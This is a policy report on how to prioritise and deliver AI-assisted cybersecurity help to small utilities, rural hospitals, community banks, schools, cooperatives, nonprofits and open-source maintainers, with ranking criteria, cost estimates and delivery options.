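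The agencies judged that the attackers were probably still exploring and preparing. They listed manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial facilities as the most targeted sectors. They said AI dramatically reduces the expertise and time needed to attack industrial equipment. Few criminals used to know how to communicate with a pump controller, and fewer would have learned just to attack a small town. An AI model that can read the documentation removes much of that protection. The agencies didn't say which model the attackers used, and nothing in the advisory suggests that they needed a Mythos-class one. Owners of exposed S7 controllers may therefore have already run out of time to prepare.

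The advisory also shows that official advice goes far beyond what a small utility can do. It recommends that owners list every controller, test each update in a separate development environment, install specialised intrusion detection and watch for unusual traffic. But owners may not even know that their controllers are exposed if a contractor set up the remote access. John Watters, the head of a security company, told SC Media that even a water utility with 900 employees may have one IT person for everything from email to the treatment plant. Watters and the other executives quoted in the article sell security products, but staffing figures from the water sector support his point.

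#### What an outage does, and what utilities have asked for

In written testimony in November, Markwayne Mullin, the US homeland security secretary, described past Iranian attacks as localised and minimal in effect, according to Report's *US warns of increased Iranian cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026). He warned that weak systems could still have devastating consequences. Abrupt changes in pressure can burst water pipes, and a burst main or a burnt-out pump takes time to replace. Hospitals need water to sterilise instruments, run their climate control and put out fires, so losing it could force them to postpone surgery or turn away emergency patients. In a Dartmouth College exercise that simulated the loss of water to two New Hampshire towns, doctors and emergency workers had to make decisions very quickly and with little information.

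According to CSIS, attackers tried to poison Israel's water supply in April 2020 by raising chlorine levels, and another attack in July 2020 targeted agricultural pumps. Operators in the United States doubt that anyone could easily poison their water remotely, partly because treatment depends on physical processes that staff can check by hand.

Since July, the National Association of Water Companies has asked Congress for a new organisation that would help the EPA write uniform security standards, as a similar body does for the electricity grid. The American Water Works Association has asked for money, wider eligibility for training and better sharing of information. But when Iowa and two other states sued the EPA in 2023 over a requirement to check cybersecurity during water inspections, water associations joined the case, and the agency withdrew the requirement. The sector will probably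 be more receptive to a programme that offers help than to one that begins with an inspection.

### Rural and small hospitals

The federal government classes about 1,400 rural hospitals as critical access hospitals. They have at most 25 inpatient beds and are often the only hospital for many miles. In a February letter to the US health department, the National Rural Health Association (2026) described limited IT staff, outdated hardware, poor internet connections and employees who often fill several roles. The letter was about AI in patient care and predates Mythos, but a hospital with these problems would also struggle to use any security tool that needs a skilled operator.

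A small hospital runs a health-record system from an outside company, along with scanners, monitors and drug pumps whose software only the manufacturer may change. The association says that rural hospitals often lack the bargaining power to get vendors to accept liability when something goes wrong. That presumably also makes it hard for them to get faster patches.

Criminals use ransomware to lock an organisation's files and demand payment to release them. When an attack shuts down a rural hospital's systems, ambulances often have to take patients elsewhere, and the next hospital may be an hour away. Staff can keep records on paper for a while, but they lose quick access to test results, scans and lists of allergies. The financial damage can last much longer. St Margaret's Health in Spring Valley, Illinois, closed in 2023 and partly blamed a ransomware attack two years earlier that had stopped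 it from billing insurers for months.

The association asked the government to match its investment in medical AI with investment in rural readiness, including internet connections, newer systems, security and trained staff. It also asked for predictable payment, because hospitals with thin margins can't cover the initial cost of licences and training.

### Community banks and credit unions

In May, sources told Reuters that smaller banks could not use Mythos, partly because of its price. Mythos Preview cost five times as much as Anthropic's best widely available model at the time, according to ARY News's copy of the story. One source added that smaller banks lacked the processing power to use the model. That is a little puzzling, since Mythos runs on computers that Anthropic provides or rents. The source may have meant the machines a bank would need to reproduce its systems and test them.

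The price has since fallen by about two-thirds, but the large banks' experience suggests another problem. Mythos found hundreds to thousands of flaws of low to moderate severity in their systems, and it was good at combining several of them into a serious attack. The banks therefore had to fix flaws they might once have left for weeks, sometimes within days, and they expected to take systems offline more often. A bank with a few IT employees could not keep up that pace even if someone else paid for the model.

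A community bank also could not repair most of its own software. It usually rents its core banking system, which keeps the accounts and processes payments, from one of a few companies such as Fiserv, FIS or Jack Henry. Only the vendor can search that code for flaws and fix them. In late 2023, ransomware at one technology supplier caused outages at about 60 credit unions, though as far as is known the credit unions had done nothing wrong.

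A bank outage stops people from paying rent or receiving wages. Deposit insurance covers the failure of a bank, but it doesn't help customers whose cards don't work during an outage. Banks also can't switch to manual operation, the way a pump can be turned by hand, because the accounts exist only in software.

In other respects, these institutions are better prepared than most of the groups in the table. Federal and state examiners check their security regularly, so even a very small bank has written plans and someone responsible for them. Bank regulators can also examine the technology companies that serve banks, but the National Credit Union Administration lacks this power over credit unions' suppliers and has repeatedly asked Congress for it. In 2026 the banks asked for access to what the Glasswing members learned, and by May the large banks were already passing on some findings.

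### Local governments and schools

The Census Bureau counts about 91,000 local governments. Nearly 40,000 are special districts, each with a single task such as water supply or fire protection, so many of the water utilities in the table are also in this row. The other local governments range from Los Angeles County to townships where a part-time clerk runs the only computer. They hold tax and court records, pay benefits and answer emergency calls, so an outage can delay house sales, benefit payments and ambulances.

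The Texas Department of Information Resources estimates that local bodies were the target of over 90 per cent of the attacks on government in the state in 2023, according to Deloitte. Because local bodies also make up most of the governments in Texas, the figure is a more useful guide to where help must go than to how likely any one town is to be attacked.

Schools depend even more on suppliers. In May 2026, criminals exploited a flaw in Canvas, an online platform teachers use to set work and communicate with students. Cleaveland reports that they stole usernames, email addresses, enrolment details and private messages, and disrupted classes for 30 million users at more than 8,000 schools, colleges and universities around the world. She doesn't claim that the attackers used AI. No school could have found or fixed the flaw, because the code belongs to Canvas's maker, Instructure. The attack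 supports the case for repair at the source, because advance access for one supplier could have protected all of these institutions. Cleaveland notes that educational technology already lagged behind other industries in patching.

In December 2024 an intruder used a stolen password to copy student records from PowerSchool, another widely used education company. Searching for software flaws would not have prevented this theft, so a planner who wants to protect schools would have to ask a few dozen suppliers about their account security as well as their code. Schools can usually teach for some days without their computers, but they cannot recall a child's medical or disciplinary record once it has leaked.

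In a small country, one attack can affect every level of government at once. Vanuatu, a lower-middle-income Pacific state of about 300,000 people, lost its government email and websites in November 2022. Schools, hospitals and emergency services used the same network. Officials went back to pen and paper and private email accounts for about a month, and Australia sent specialists to help with the repair. Sharing one network made the failure broader, but it may have been the only network Vanuatu could afford to staff. A plan designed for American states and counties would not work in such a country.

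American state and local officials mostly ask for steady funding. The top request to Congress from the National Association of State Chief Information Officers (NASCIO) is to renew a federal cybersecurity grant programme.

### Small electric cooperatives

Electric cooperatives are owned by their customers and supply power mainly in rural areas. There are nearly 900, serving about 42 million people. The typical small cooperative has line workers, an office and a small IT team that handles billing, remote meters and substation controls. Controllers in the energy sector can be the same makes as those in water plants. Rob Lee, head of Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, said the July attackers also had victims outside the water sector. The August advisory lists energy among the main targets.

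A power cut stops more services than any other outage here. Water pumps, mobile phone masts and the oxygen machines that some patients use at home all need electricity. In the best-known attack on a cooperative, in 2021, Delta-Montrose Electric Association in Colorado lost 90 per cent of its internal computer functions and more than 20 years of records. Customers could not pay their bills in the normal way for weeks, but they still had electricity because the grid's controls were kept separate from the office network.

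Intruders can also stay in a network for months without disrupting service. The municipal electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, which is similar in size to a small cooperative, learned in 2023 that the Chinese group Volt Typhoon had been in its network. Investigators later found that the group had been there for more than 300 days. Service never failed, so no outage alerted the utility. Finding such an intruder requires someone to examine logs routinely, and small utilities seldom have anyone who does.

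Mandatory security standards cover the high-voltage grid but not most of the local lines that small cooperatives run. But cooperatives are used to pooling resources. They jointly own power plants and software companies, and they send repair crews to one another after storms. Their association has asked Congress to renew a federal programme that pays for security at rural and municipal utilities.

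### Community nonprofits

Charities are by far the largest group and the hardest to describe. The roughly 1.5 million registered in the United States include universities and hospital chains, but most are small. A food bank or volunteer fire department usually has no technical employee and relies on a few laptops, hosted email and a cloud database of donors.

The main risk to charities is through their accounts and suppliers. In 2020, ransomware criminals stole data about the donors and clients of some 13,000 organisations from Blackbaud, which sells fundraising software. The harm from such a theft depends on what the charity does. A leaked donor list embarrasses a museum, but a theft from a domestic violence refuge could expose its residents' addresses. An outage can also leave families without food parcels or the childcare that parents need to get to work.

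Nonprofits have no common security regulator and no association, like those for water and banking, to negotiate with an AI company for them. Cleaveland, in an essay that is the closest thing to a request on their behalf, asks for hands-on help from people nonprofits already trust. Even finding the charities that matter most to a town would take local knowledge, because the federal register of tax-exempt organisations doesn't show which one runs the only shelter in a county.

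### Volunteer maintainers of open-source software

Nobody knows how many volunteers maintain open-source software that others depend on. There are at least thousands of such projects, and some of the most widely used have one or two active maintainers. These maintainers have the technical skill that everyone else in the table lacks, but they are short of time and often aren't paid for their work.

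If a software maintainer falls ill, the software keeps running, but nobody fixes the next flaw. Overwork also gives attackers an opening. In 2024, a Microsoft engineer noticed that logins on a test machine were taking half a second too long and traced the delay to XZ Utils, a compression tool in most versions of Linux. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had spent more than two years gaining the trust of the tool's tired volunteer maintainer, and had then hidden code in it that would have let an intruder take over servers. Scans for accidental mistakes aren't designed to catch flaws that a colleague plants on purpose, but a model that reads every change might catch them.

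Software maintainers had a backlog of unpatched flaws in 2026, so they mainly asked for fewer and better reports. They could use a Mythos-class model directly because they already write the code, whereas few town halls could. But a model that only finds more flaws would add to their backlog. They need it to write and test patches, or another person to share the work.

### Weaknesses the sectors share

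Except for the maintainers, all these groups lack people more than tools. Money is only part of the reason. A town of 1,700 does not have a full week's work for a security specialist, and a specialist who did move there would have no colleagues and nobody to cover for them during holidays. Several towns, clinics or cooperatives together could keep one specialist busy.

Old systems are a problem for most of these sectors, though to different degrees. David Kertai of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology think tank, finds in *Improving State and Local Government Cybersecurity* (2026) that state and local governments' dependence on old infrastructure makes modern commercial products harder and more expensive to adopt. Utilities and hospitals also have machines that do physical work, and stopping one for an update may be unsafe. Small charities and many schools have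 largely avoided the problem of old systems by renting software online.

The most general weakness is dependence on suppliers, which can expose customers even when the supplier's software has no flaw that they could patch. In August 2026, Micro-Comm, which supplies the water sector, disclosed a data breach, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US water sector hack raises concerns over Iran-linked cyberattacks*. The FBI told the company that the thieves had not specifically targeted it. Micro-Comm advised its customers to change their passwords, and each customer then had to hear the advice and act on it. Small customers can't bargain for better terms individually. Kertai recommends minimum standards for products and legal liability for vendors.

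Because several sectors share these weaknesses, the same specialists and suppliers can help them, but each sector needs different help. A water operator needs to practise running the plant by hand, and a hospital needs a way to treat patients while its records are unavailable. A bank needs assurance from its core provider, and a refuge needs above all to keep its files secret.

Many state governments say they cannot give under-resourced sectors enough shared help. In September 2026, NASCIO published a report on this with GDIT, a technology contractor. Jones (2026), in *State authorities warn they lack resources to address cyber threat*, writes that state officials say they need more money, staff and federal support to protect sectors such as water, energy and healthcare. Nearly 90 per cent of the state chief information officers surveyed were highly concerned about attacks on critical infrastructure,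 and 73 per cent included its protection in a statewide plan, but fewer had budgets to match. StateScoop's *States confront growing cyber gaps as critical infrastructure threats rise, report finds* reports that 65 per cent of the budgets fund such protection for the state's own agencies, only 31 per cent fund it for local governments and special districts, and 22 per cent have no dedicated money for it.

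GDIT sells services to governments and has an interest in larger budgets, but a separate survey is consistent with its findings. Deloitte's *State CISOs Report Lower Confidence Across the Public Sector Cyber Ecosystem* (2026) found that 26 per cent of state security chiefs were very or extremely confident that their state's information was safe, down from 48 per cent in 2022. Deloitte also has government clients, but it surveyed officials in all 50 states.

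Money would not remove every obstacle. NASCIO and GDIT's *The Expanding Cyber Perimeter* also lists limited authority among the states' problems. A state's technology office may run the network for the governor's departments but have no power to make a water district unplug a controller, or even to find out whether the district has one.

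## Deciding which institutions come first

EPA's *Prioritization Framework for Technical Cybersecurity Support to Public Water Systems* (2022) says that the EPA and CISA had so far promptly helped the US water systems that asked, so they had not needed to choose between them. The EPA drew up a method for choosing anyway, in case a newly found flaw affected many systems at once and most of them could not fix it. AI models that find flaws by the thousand make that more likely. A head start for several sectors would also require choices from the first day, because Project Glasswing took two months to reach about 200 organisations and the water sector alone has around 50,000 community systems.

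### Criticality and maturity

The most detailed method comes from a 2025 report that coined the term "differential access", which means shaping who can use an AI capability so that defenders gain more from it than attackers. Ee and Kraprayoon, who helped write the report, look back on it in *Beyond Glasswing* (2026).

The report rates organisations on criticality and maturity, and uses the two ratings to sort them into three priority groups. Criticality is how much depends on the organisation, either because other people's software and security rely on it or because it keeps an essential service running. Maturity is how well the organisation already protects itself and how ready it is to adopt new AI tools.

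| Group | Criticality | Maturity | Examples | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keystone defenders | High | High | Apple, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, CrowdStrike | First |
| Low-maturity critical actors | High | Low | Many energy, water and transport operators | First |
| Force multipliers | Lower | High | Independent security researchers, universities | Second |

Low-maturity critical actors are in the first tier because an attack on them could endanger the public as much as an attack on a keystone defender. They are also less likely to adopt the tools on their own. Apple has commercial reasons to use AI to protect its products, though it may not do so quickly enough. A pipeline operator or a water utility has weaker incentives and fewer staff.

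Even so, much of the help for this group would go to its suppliers. The 2025 report gives the example of energy companies. Their control equipment is often decades old, and many keep it separate from other networks, so adding AI could mean rebuilding the system. Some must also document changes for regulators, and many have nobody who could run an AI tool. It is easier to start with the equipment makers, the integrators who install the systems, and the managed security providers, which monitor and protect many clients at once. The report suggests simpler tools for the operators themselves, which would list every connected device and flag unusual traffic to help with misconfigurations.

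Working through suppliers also resolves a conflict within the scheme. The report advises developers to give advanced capabilities only to organisations that meet a basic security standard, and many low-maturity organisations do not meet it. A supplier that does can use the model and pass the results on to them.

No group covers organisations that score low on both measures. A food bank would score low on both, and a village water utility might too, because the criteria for criticality include market share and number of users. A utility with 900 customers is not critical by those criteria, even though the water sector is critical. A planner who rates institutions one at a time could therefore leave out nearly every member of a sector that belongs in the first tier.

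### Reach, consequence, recovery and shared dependencies

In their 2026 article, Ee and Kraprayoon suggest four more specific criteria, including reach and consequence. Reach is the number of customers an organisation can pass better protection on to, which favours cloud companies and managed security providers. Consequence is the harm a successful attack would do, which favours operators of water, energy, transport and communications systems, and parts of the defence industry.

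The third criterion is time to recover. Ee and Kraprayoon note that a well-protected part of the electricity grid may be working again within hours, whereas a damaged water plant could take days to restore. Corman (2026) said in *Research-Driven Resilience*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, that replacing heavy equipment could take months, or years if many utilities needed the same parts at once.

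The fourth is shared dependencies, meaning software or hardware that many sectors use. Attackers recently slipped malicious code into LiteLLM, a widely used component of AI software, to steal the credentials of anyone who installed it. Network devices are another example, since a clinic and an oil refinery may well use the same model of firewall. According to the security company Mandiant, the four vulnerabilities attackers exploited most often in 2024 were all in equipment at the edge of a network.

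Corman's team ranked sectors mainly by time in his own project, UnDisruptable27, which aims to prepare American communities for a possible conflict in 2027. They began with the functions whose loss would contribute to deaths or panic within 24 to 48 hours: energy, food, healthcare and water. They set aside energy and healthcare because both already have cybersecurity rules and are better prepared. They then chose water over food, because stockpiles and substitutes mean the harm from a food disruption could take weeks or months to develop.

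That left water, which has far too many systems for one project to cover. Most hospitals can operate for only two to four hours after losing their water supply, so the team narrowed the list to about 6,000 towns with hospitals. Within those towns, it focused on attacks that would destroy equipment. It is now working with about a dozen pilot communities, or roughly one hospital town in 500.

Corman acknowledges that other important customers, such as energy companies, might not get the same protection. But anyone can see from his method why a town was left out, and someone who cares more about dialysis centres could repeat the steps and get a different list. The team also looks for utilities with little security expertise, because the method needs to work for them too.

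### Small utilities and the figure of 100 million people

In June, Anthropic used the figure of 100 million people to describe most of its new partners, but it did not say that applicants had to reach that number. The figure concerned attacks on a partner's code. The number of people at risk is a sensible criterion for choosing software makers.

As a general test, however, it would exclude almost every institution that delivers a service locally. A water utility serving 5,000 people has one twenty-thousandth of the required reach. But 20,000 such utilities would serve 100 million people, as many as a partner that passes:

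20,000 utilities × 5,000 people = 100,000,000 people

These are round numbers for illustration, and many real systems serve fewer than 5,000 people. It makes sense to add small utilities together because they can fail at the same time, as the July attacks on towns with the same controllers showed. Elisity, a security vendor with an interest in the matter, writes that the same integrators and repair crews often serve dozens of utilities in a region, using the same tools. If the utilities failed separately, years apart, adding them together would be misleading, because neighbours could help with each local failure.

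The test could still protect these towns indirectly if the maker of their controllers passed it. A company whose equipment runs 20,000 utilities would reach the threshold if the count included everyone those utilities serve. Evidently nobody counted this way in April, since Corman says the first Glasswing group included no maker of industrial control systems. Even with this count, a smaller vendor would fail. If it served 300 utilities of 5,000 people each, it would affect 1.5 million people, or 1.5 per cent of the threshold, so neither the vendor nor its customers would qualify.

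The EPA had already faced this problem with a confidential federal list of critical infrastructure. To qualify, a water system generally had to meet at least two conditions, such as that its disruption could cause more than 2,500 immediate deaths or more than $25 billion of economic damage in the first year. Far fewer than one per cent of water systems qualified. These tended to be the largest, which usually have the most resources, so the EPA decided not to use the list to allocate help.

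AI developers have also begun to offer support to smaller organisations. In September, OpenAI announced *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, a $1 billion commitment to subsidised access, training and support for those who protect essential services. Even at that size, the programme will have to reach some institutions before others.

### A worked ranking

The following example shows how much the order depends on the weights. All four candidates are invented, and the scores are illustrative:

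- a water utility that serves 5,000 people;
- a vendor that supplies control software to 300 such utilities, and so affects 1.5 million people;
- a county hospital that serves 40,000 people;
- a payment processor for community banks with 12 million customers between them.

Each candidate gets 1 to 5 points on each of Ee and Kraprayoon's four criteria. For reach, it gets 1 point if it affects fewer than 10,000 people and another point for each tenfold increase, up to 5 for more than 10 million. The other three scores are judgements. The utility gets 5 for recovery because a burnt-out pump may take months to replace, and the processor gets 2 because it probably has a standby site.

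The first set of weights is 40 per cent for reach, 30 for consequence, 20 for shared dependencies and 10 for recovery time. The second set swaps the weights for reach and recovery time.

| Invented candidate | Reach | Consequence | Recovery time | Shared dependencies | Total if reach counts most | Total if recovery counts most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small water utility | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2.3 (4th) | 3.5 (2nd) |
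| Vendor to 300 utilities | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4.3 (1st) | 4.6 (1st) |
| County hospital | 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3.0 (3rd) | 3.3 (3rd) |
| Bank processor | 5 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3.8 (2nd) | 2.9 (4th) |

The vendor ranks first both times, while the utility and the processor swap places. The vendor's ranking supports the 2025 report's advice to begin with suppliers, even though this vendor would fall far short of 100 million people. If the weights on consequence and shared dependencies stay the same, the processor remains second until the weight on reach falls to 20 per cent. A planner who weights reach and recovery equally would therefore still help the processor before the hospital or the utility.

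Some of the scores are too close to give a reliable ranking. If the hospital scored 4 for recovery instead of 3, it would overtake the utility in the last column. Atlantic Council's *Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity Prioritization* (2023) sets out a method for ranking critical organisations across sectors, but Atlantic Council warns that data on how long organisations take to recover from cyberattacks do not exist at scale. Until they do, planners should treat candidates with close scores as tied.

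The ranking also depends on how reach is scaled. The processor affects 2,400 times as many people as the utility, so if reach were scored by head count, almost any weight on it would put the utility last. The scores also treat the candidates as independent, which they may not be. If the utility supplies the county hospital, protecting its pumps also protects the hospital. Raising the utility's score for shared dependencies from 1 to 3 to reflect this would give it 3.9 in the last column, but it would still rank last, at 2.7, when reach counts most.

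The table leaves out whether a candidate needs the help. The EPA asks what skills and money a water system has, whether anyone else could assist it and how much risk the assistance would remove. The bank processor probably has a security team and could pay for a model itself, so giving it a subsidised place might change very little, however high its score.

The EPA also declines to rank any system permanently, because the right weights depend on the threat. After the July attacks, for instance, a small utility with one of the two affected controllers on the open internet should have had priority over a larger one without any.

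### How rankings go wrong

Without published criteria, early access may go to organisations that already know the developer. Four Comcast employees argued this in a May paper for Aspen Digital, writing that excluded organisations have to guess whether "risk, relevance, or relationships" explained the decision. They also warned that no single company knows all the technology that different sectors use, so whole areas of infrastructure may get no early access. Comcast has since run Mythos across 258 of its own systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Comcast's Elizabeth Chernow Presses for Published Rules on Who Gets Early Access* (2026). Its employees were still calling for published rules in the autumn, and a small hospital has much more reason to want them.

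Published rules can also favour the best-prepared organisations. BSA, the trade association for business software companies, proposed in September giving priority to "established actors" in defensive cybersecurity with the expertise and operational maturity to use the models. That is a reasonable way to decide who should operate a powerful model, but it would put a rural hospital near the end of the queue for protection. A programme therefore needs separate criteria for the two decisions.

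Waiting for applications has a similar effect, because the EPA's method ranks only the water systems that ask for help, and many of the utilities outside WaterISAC may not know they are at risk or that help exists. A planner should therefore rank the institutions on a register or a contractor's client list, and approach those that rank highest.

Another mistake is to define "critical" so broadly that it excludes nobody. The US government recognises 16 critical infrastructure sectors, and Ee and Kraprayoon point out that these include shopping malls. The June executive order on AI and security is more specific, naming rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, but only as examples (Ropes & Gray, *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order*, 2026). Broad definitions are politically attractive because few things are harder for a politician than telling a community that its infrastructure matters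 less (Peterson, *What to Do About Small Companies Running Critical Infrastructure*, 2022).

Ee and Kraprayoon recommend starting from CISA's list of 55 national critical functions, such as "supply water". Starting there makes it easier to ask what would happen if a service stopped, but the list has so far been of little use locally. *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022), a report by the US government's audit office, GAO, found that most of the people interviewed were not involved with the list, had not heard of it or did not understand its purpose. Officials said that people with local responsibilities knew the least about it.

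The GAO also examined the older list that the EPA had rejected. Nine of 12 CISA officials and all 10 infrastructure representatives doubted that it was relevant or useful, partly because it did not reflect the threat of cyberattacks. No more than 14 of the 56 states and territories had sent updates in any year since 2017. A priority list for AI-assisted defence will need staff to update it, and should not depend on states volunteering information.

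The hardest mistake to notice is leaving out people who have no alternative. Two towns of 5,000 get the same score for reach even if one can draw water from its neighbour and the other has a single well field. The EPA would give the second town higher priority. The same reasoning applies to the only hospital within an hour's drive or the only domestic violence refuge in a county. Neither is in the four sectors the US government calls lifelines (transport, water, energy and communications).

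A weighted total can easily hide serious harm to a small number of people, because a low score for reach cancels out a high score for harm. It would be safer to ask separately whether an institution's users have alternatives, and to reserve some places for institutions whose users have none. How many places to reserve is a political choice, and each one would delay help for somebody else. Local officials would have to nominate many of these institutions because national registers do not identify them.

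## Choosing between model access, finished tools and hands-on help

After deciding which institutions to help first, planners still have to choose what to give them. The five main options are direct use of the model, a finished product built on it, protection by a managed security provider that has the model, early warnings and patches, and a person who comes and does the work. These options protect against different attacks and need very different amounts of staff time, so a small utility could be near the top of the priority list and still have no use for the model itself.

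### Direct use and what it costs

Using a model directly suits organisations that write software. Their engineers give the model the source code, check the flaws it reports and make the repairs. Anthropic also expected Glasswing partners to test compiled programs without the source code and to simulate attacks on their own systems. In theory, a hospital or utility that buys all its software could examine a supplier's program or probe its own network. But it could only report a flaw in the program, not repair it. A careless probe can also stop an old controller that is running a pump. To run such tests safely, the institution would need spare equipment and someone who can tell when the model is about to do damage. Ee and Kraprayoon call this capacity to supervise a new tool a "trust layer" and note that it takes time to develop.

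Paying for the model is the easy part. Suppose a vendor's control software runs 300 water utilities and has a million lines of code. At about ten tokens a line, that is 10 million tokens. If a thorough scan goes through all the code 50 times to check for different possible flaws, and generates one token of output for every 20 tokens of input, the vendor would pay for 500 million input tokens and 25 million output tokens.

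One of the 300 utilities has no code to scan, so its operator asks the model to check about 300 pages of manuals, network diagrams and controller settings for weaknesses. This takes 200,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens. The table uses list prices, including Anthropic's prices for Mythos 5 and the cheaper, publicly available Sonnet 5.

| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Vendor scans its code | Utility checks its settings |
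|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | $25 / $125 | $15,625 | $7.50 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | $10 / $50 | $6,250 | $3.00 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $5,000 | $2.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $2 / $10 | $1,250 | $0.60 |

The amounts of text are assumptions, and a real scan could cost several times more or less. Anthropic halved the price of Mythos 5 for jobs submitted in batches. But CloudZero, which sells software for tracking cloud costs, cites independent tests in which Fable 5.2 at its highest effort setting cost roughly twice as much per task as its predecessor, even though each token was cheaper. Fable 5.2 has the same token prices as Mythos 5.2.

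The vendor would spend far more on labour than on the scan. If the scan reports 100 suspected flaws and each takes half a day to check, the checks will take 50 days. If 30 of the flaws each need a repair that takes three days to write and test, the repairs will take another 90 days. At $700 a day, the labour would cost $98,000, almost 20 times as much as the scan with Mythos 5.2. Free credits would therefore save the vendor about 5 per cent of the total. The total is still good value at about $343 for each utility that runs the software, provided the utilities install the repairs.

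The model costs the utility very little, but the operator has to find the documents, understand the answer and change the settings. If this takes three days at $400 a day, the labour costs $1,200, 500 times as much as using Mythos 5.2. The utility probably does not need Mythos for this, because spotting a missing password or an exposed controller does not require skill in finding new flaws. Anthropic's original $100 million in credits, shared equally among the 50,000 community water systems, would have given each one $2,000. That would pay for more than 800 such checks at the November price, but few utilities could act on the results of even one.

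Failure is easy to miss when institutions use a model directly. An institution still counts as helped by the developer if it never uses its account, or if it has a long list of findings that nobody has read. A programme should therefore count repairs and changed settings rather than accounts.

### Obstacles in operational technology

The 2025 report on differential access describes four obstacles for energy companies: regulation, legacy systems, isolated networks and a lack of AI expertise. These obstacles apply to small institutions in different ways.

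Regulation restricts the smallest operators least. According to the report, an international series of standards for industrial systems requires strict assessments before anyone adds AI, which can slow a large power company. But small cooperatives' local lines mostly fall outside the mandatory grid standards, and water utilities have no equivalent standards.

Legacy systems affect nearly everybody. A decades-old controller cannot run an AI tool, so the tool has to run on a separate machine and read the traffic between devices.

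A model that runs in a developer's data centre also has no access to a control system that is isolated from other networks. The operator could copy the settings out by hand, or buy a device that lets data leave the plant but lets nothing in. Connecting the plant to the internet would be easiest, but it would remove one of the plant's best protections. After the July attacks, a planner should be very wary of any security tool that needs a new connection to a pump.

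The fourth obstacle is a lack of AI expertise. A water operator knows what a valve should do but may not know when a model has misread a diagram or invented a setting. Such an error is more serious in a treatment plant than in an office because it could interrupt the water supply.

The report therefore suggests adding AI first to the office network, which is easier to change, less regulated and more exposed to attackers. For the plant, it favours simpler device-listing and traffic-monitoring tools, which only observe the equipment. A visitor could still replace a default password despite the four obstacles.

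### Turning a model into a tool

Ee and Kraprayoon use "translation" to mean turning a powerful model into a tool that suits a particular kind of institution. They compare it to translational research in medicine, which turns laboratory discoveries into treatments.

One proposal is to begin with digital twins, which are software copies of real equipment. National laboratories could provide twins of control systems, so that an AI tool's mistakes would not harm a real plant. AI developers would supply the models and computing power, and operators would explain where the tool did not fit their work. The builders would then improve and retest it over several rounds. People would keep control of critical decisions until the tool had proved reliable under real conditions.

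Companies may not build these tools on their own, because small utilities and hospitals are a fragmented market with little money. Ee and Kraprayoon want governments either to fund the work or to promise to buy the tools for their own networks if the tools meet a set standard.

#### UPGRADE for hospitals

Their example of direct funding is UPGRADE, a programme of ARPA-H, the US government agency that funds ambitious health research. According to ARPA-H's *UPGRADE*, healthcare technology can take over a year to patch at scale, compared with days or weeks for consumer products from diligent vendors. *Siemens Healthineers Receives ARPA-H Contract to Boost Cyber Resilience in Healthcare Devices* (Hodson, 2026) gives an average of 491 days to apply critical security updates to hospital equipment. Security teams lack the staff to install every update, and clinicians delay updates because they fear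 the updates will disrupt care.

Brendan Saltaformaggio, who leads one of the UPGRADE projects at the Georgia Institute of Technology, says hospitals buy the same standard products as any big corporation, and that these "simply do not apply in the healthcare space". He has an interest in saying so, but a tool that restarts an office computer overnight could do real harm if it restarted a patient monitor.

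The programme has four technical areas:

- a platform for managing repairs;
- digital twins of hospital equipment;
- automatic detection of software flaws;
- automatic development of defences against each flaw.

Together, these would let a hospital find a flaw in a drug pump, produce a possible repair, try it on the pump's digital twin and install it when the pump is not needed.

ARPA-H originally planned to invest more than $50 million in UPGRADE. Its *UPGRADE launches to fortify medical devices against cyber threats* puts the initial commitment at up to $43 million for ten teams, which must meet milestones to receive the money. Northeastern University is building digital twins of devices across a whole hospital. The security company Trail of Bits wants to generate and test several remedies for each flaw. Another company, Galois, is looking for ways to protect a vulnerable device by modifying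 it or the network around it.

The Siemens Healthineers project focuses more on poorer hospitals than the others do. It has $6.9 million for its first phase, and its partners include under-resourced rural hospitals. The team plans to simulate patients and staff as well as machines to work out which repairs matter most and when a scanner can be out of use, which hospitals with only one scanner especially need to know.

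TechTarget's *Georgia Tech builds network sandbox to test hospital cyber defenses* describes the Georgia Tech project, which has up to $12 million in funding and works with three health systems in Georgia. The project simulates an entire hospital, starting from a map of its network. Saltaformaggio expects any large health system to have a good inventory of its devices. A 25-bed hospital may not have one, in which case someone would have to make it before the hospital could use the tool.

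The project was also still in the first of about three years. UPGRADE dates from 2024, and its teams have mostly described what they plan to build, so it is too early to say whether the tools will shorten those 491 days. Mythos-class models might help teams find flaws and write repairs faster. They will do less to speed up trials in working hospitals, where most of the caution is needed. Translation is a sensible investment for the models of 2028, but rural hospitals need help sooner.

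Existing products can help sooner. An institution may be able to afford a licence for a device inventory or monitoring tool, but most of these products still need someone to install them, correct their mistakes and respond to their alerts. A tool may also miss an unusual device, and staff may think they are safe because they see no warnings. Unanswered alerts are the clearest sign that an institution needed a service instead of a product.

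### Providers, warnings and patches

A managed security provider answers the alerts itself. Its analysts watch many clients' systems at once, and a model can help them sort alerts and connect events that look harmless separately. This protects against intruders who use a stolen password or a weak setting, whom a code scan would miss. A provider that regularly examined the Littleton utility's logs might well have found the intruders before they had been there for 300 days.

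The client has to install sensors or monitoring software, name someone who will answer the phone at night, and decide in advance whether the provider may disconnect a computer without asking. It usually pays a regular fee based on the number of devices or employees, which many charities and small towns cannot afford at commercial rates. Cleaveland proposes shared service hubs that would charge below-market prices and get early access to defensive models from AI companies. Each hub would learn to use the models once, on behalf of all its members.

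A month without alerts may mean that there were no attacks, or that a sensor stopped sending data. The client can check that the service works by arranging a harmless test intrusion and seeing whether the provider calls. Operational technology also needs analysts who know industrial equipment. A provider that watches only the office computers would not have noticed the trouble in Braham.

A provider with access to hundreds of small utilities would be as attractive a target for attackers as SolarWinds, which sells network management software. In 2020, attackers hid malicious code in a SolarWinds update that about 18,000 organisations installed.

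Early warnings and patches are the cheapest help to provide and the easiest to extend to thousands of institutions. Each institution needs only an up-to-date list of its equipment and someone to install the patch or disconnect the affected device. A utility pays mainly for that person's time, plus any spare part needed to keep the water running.

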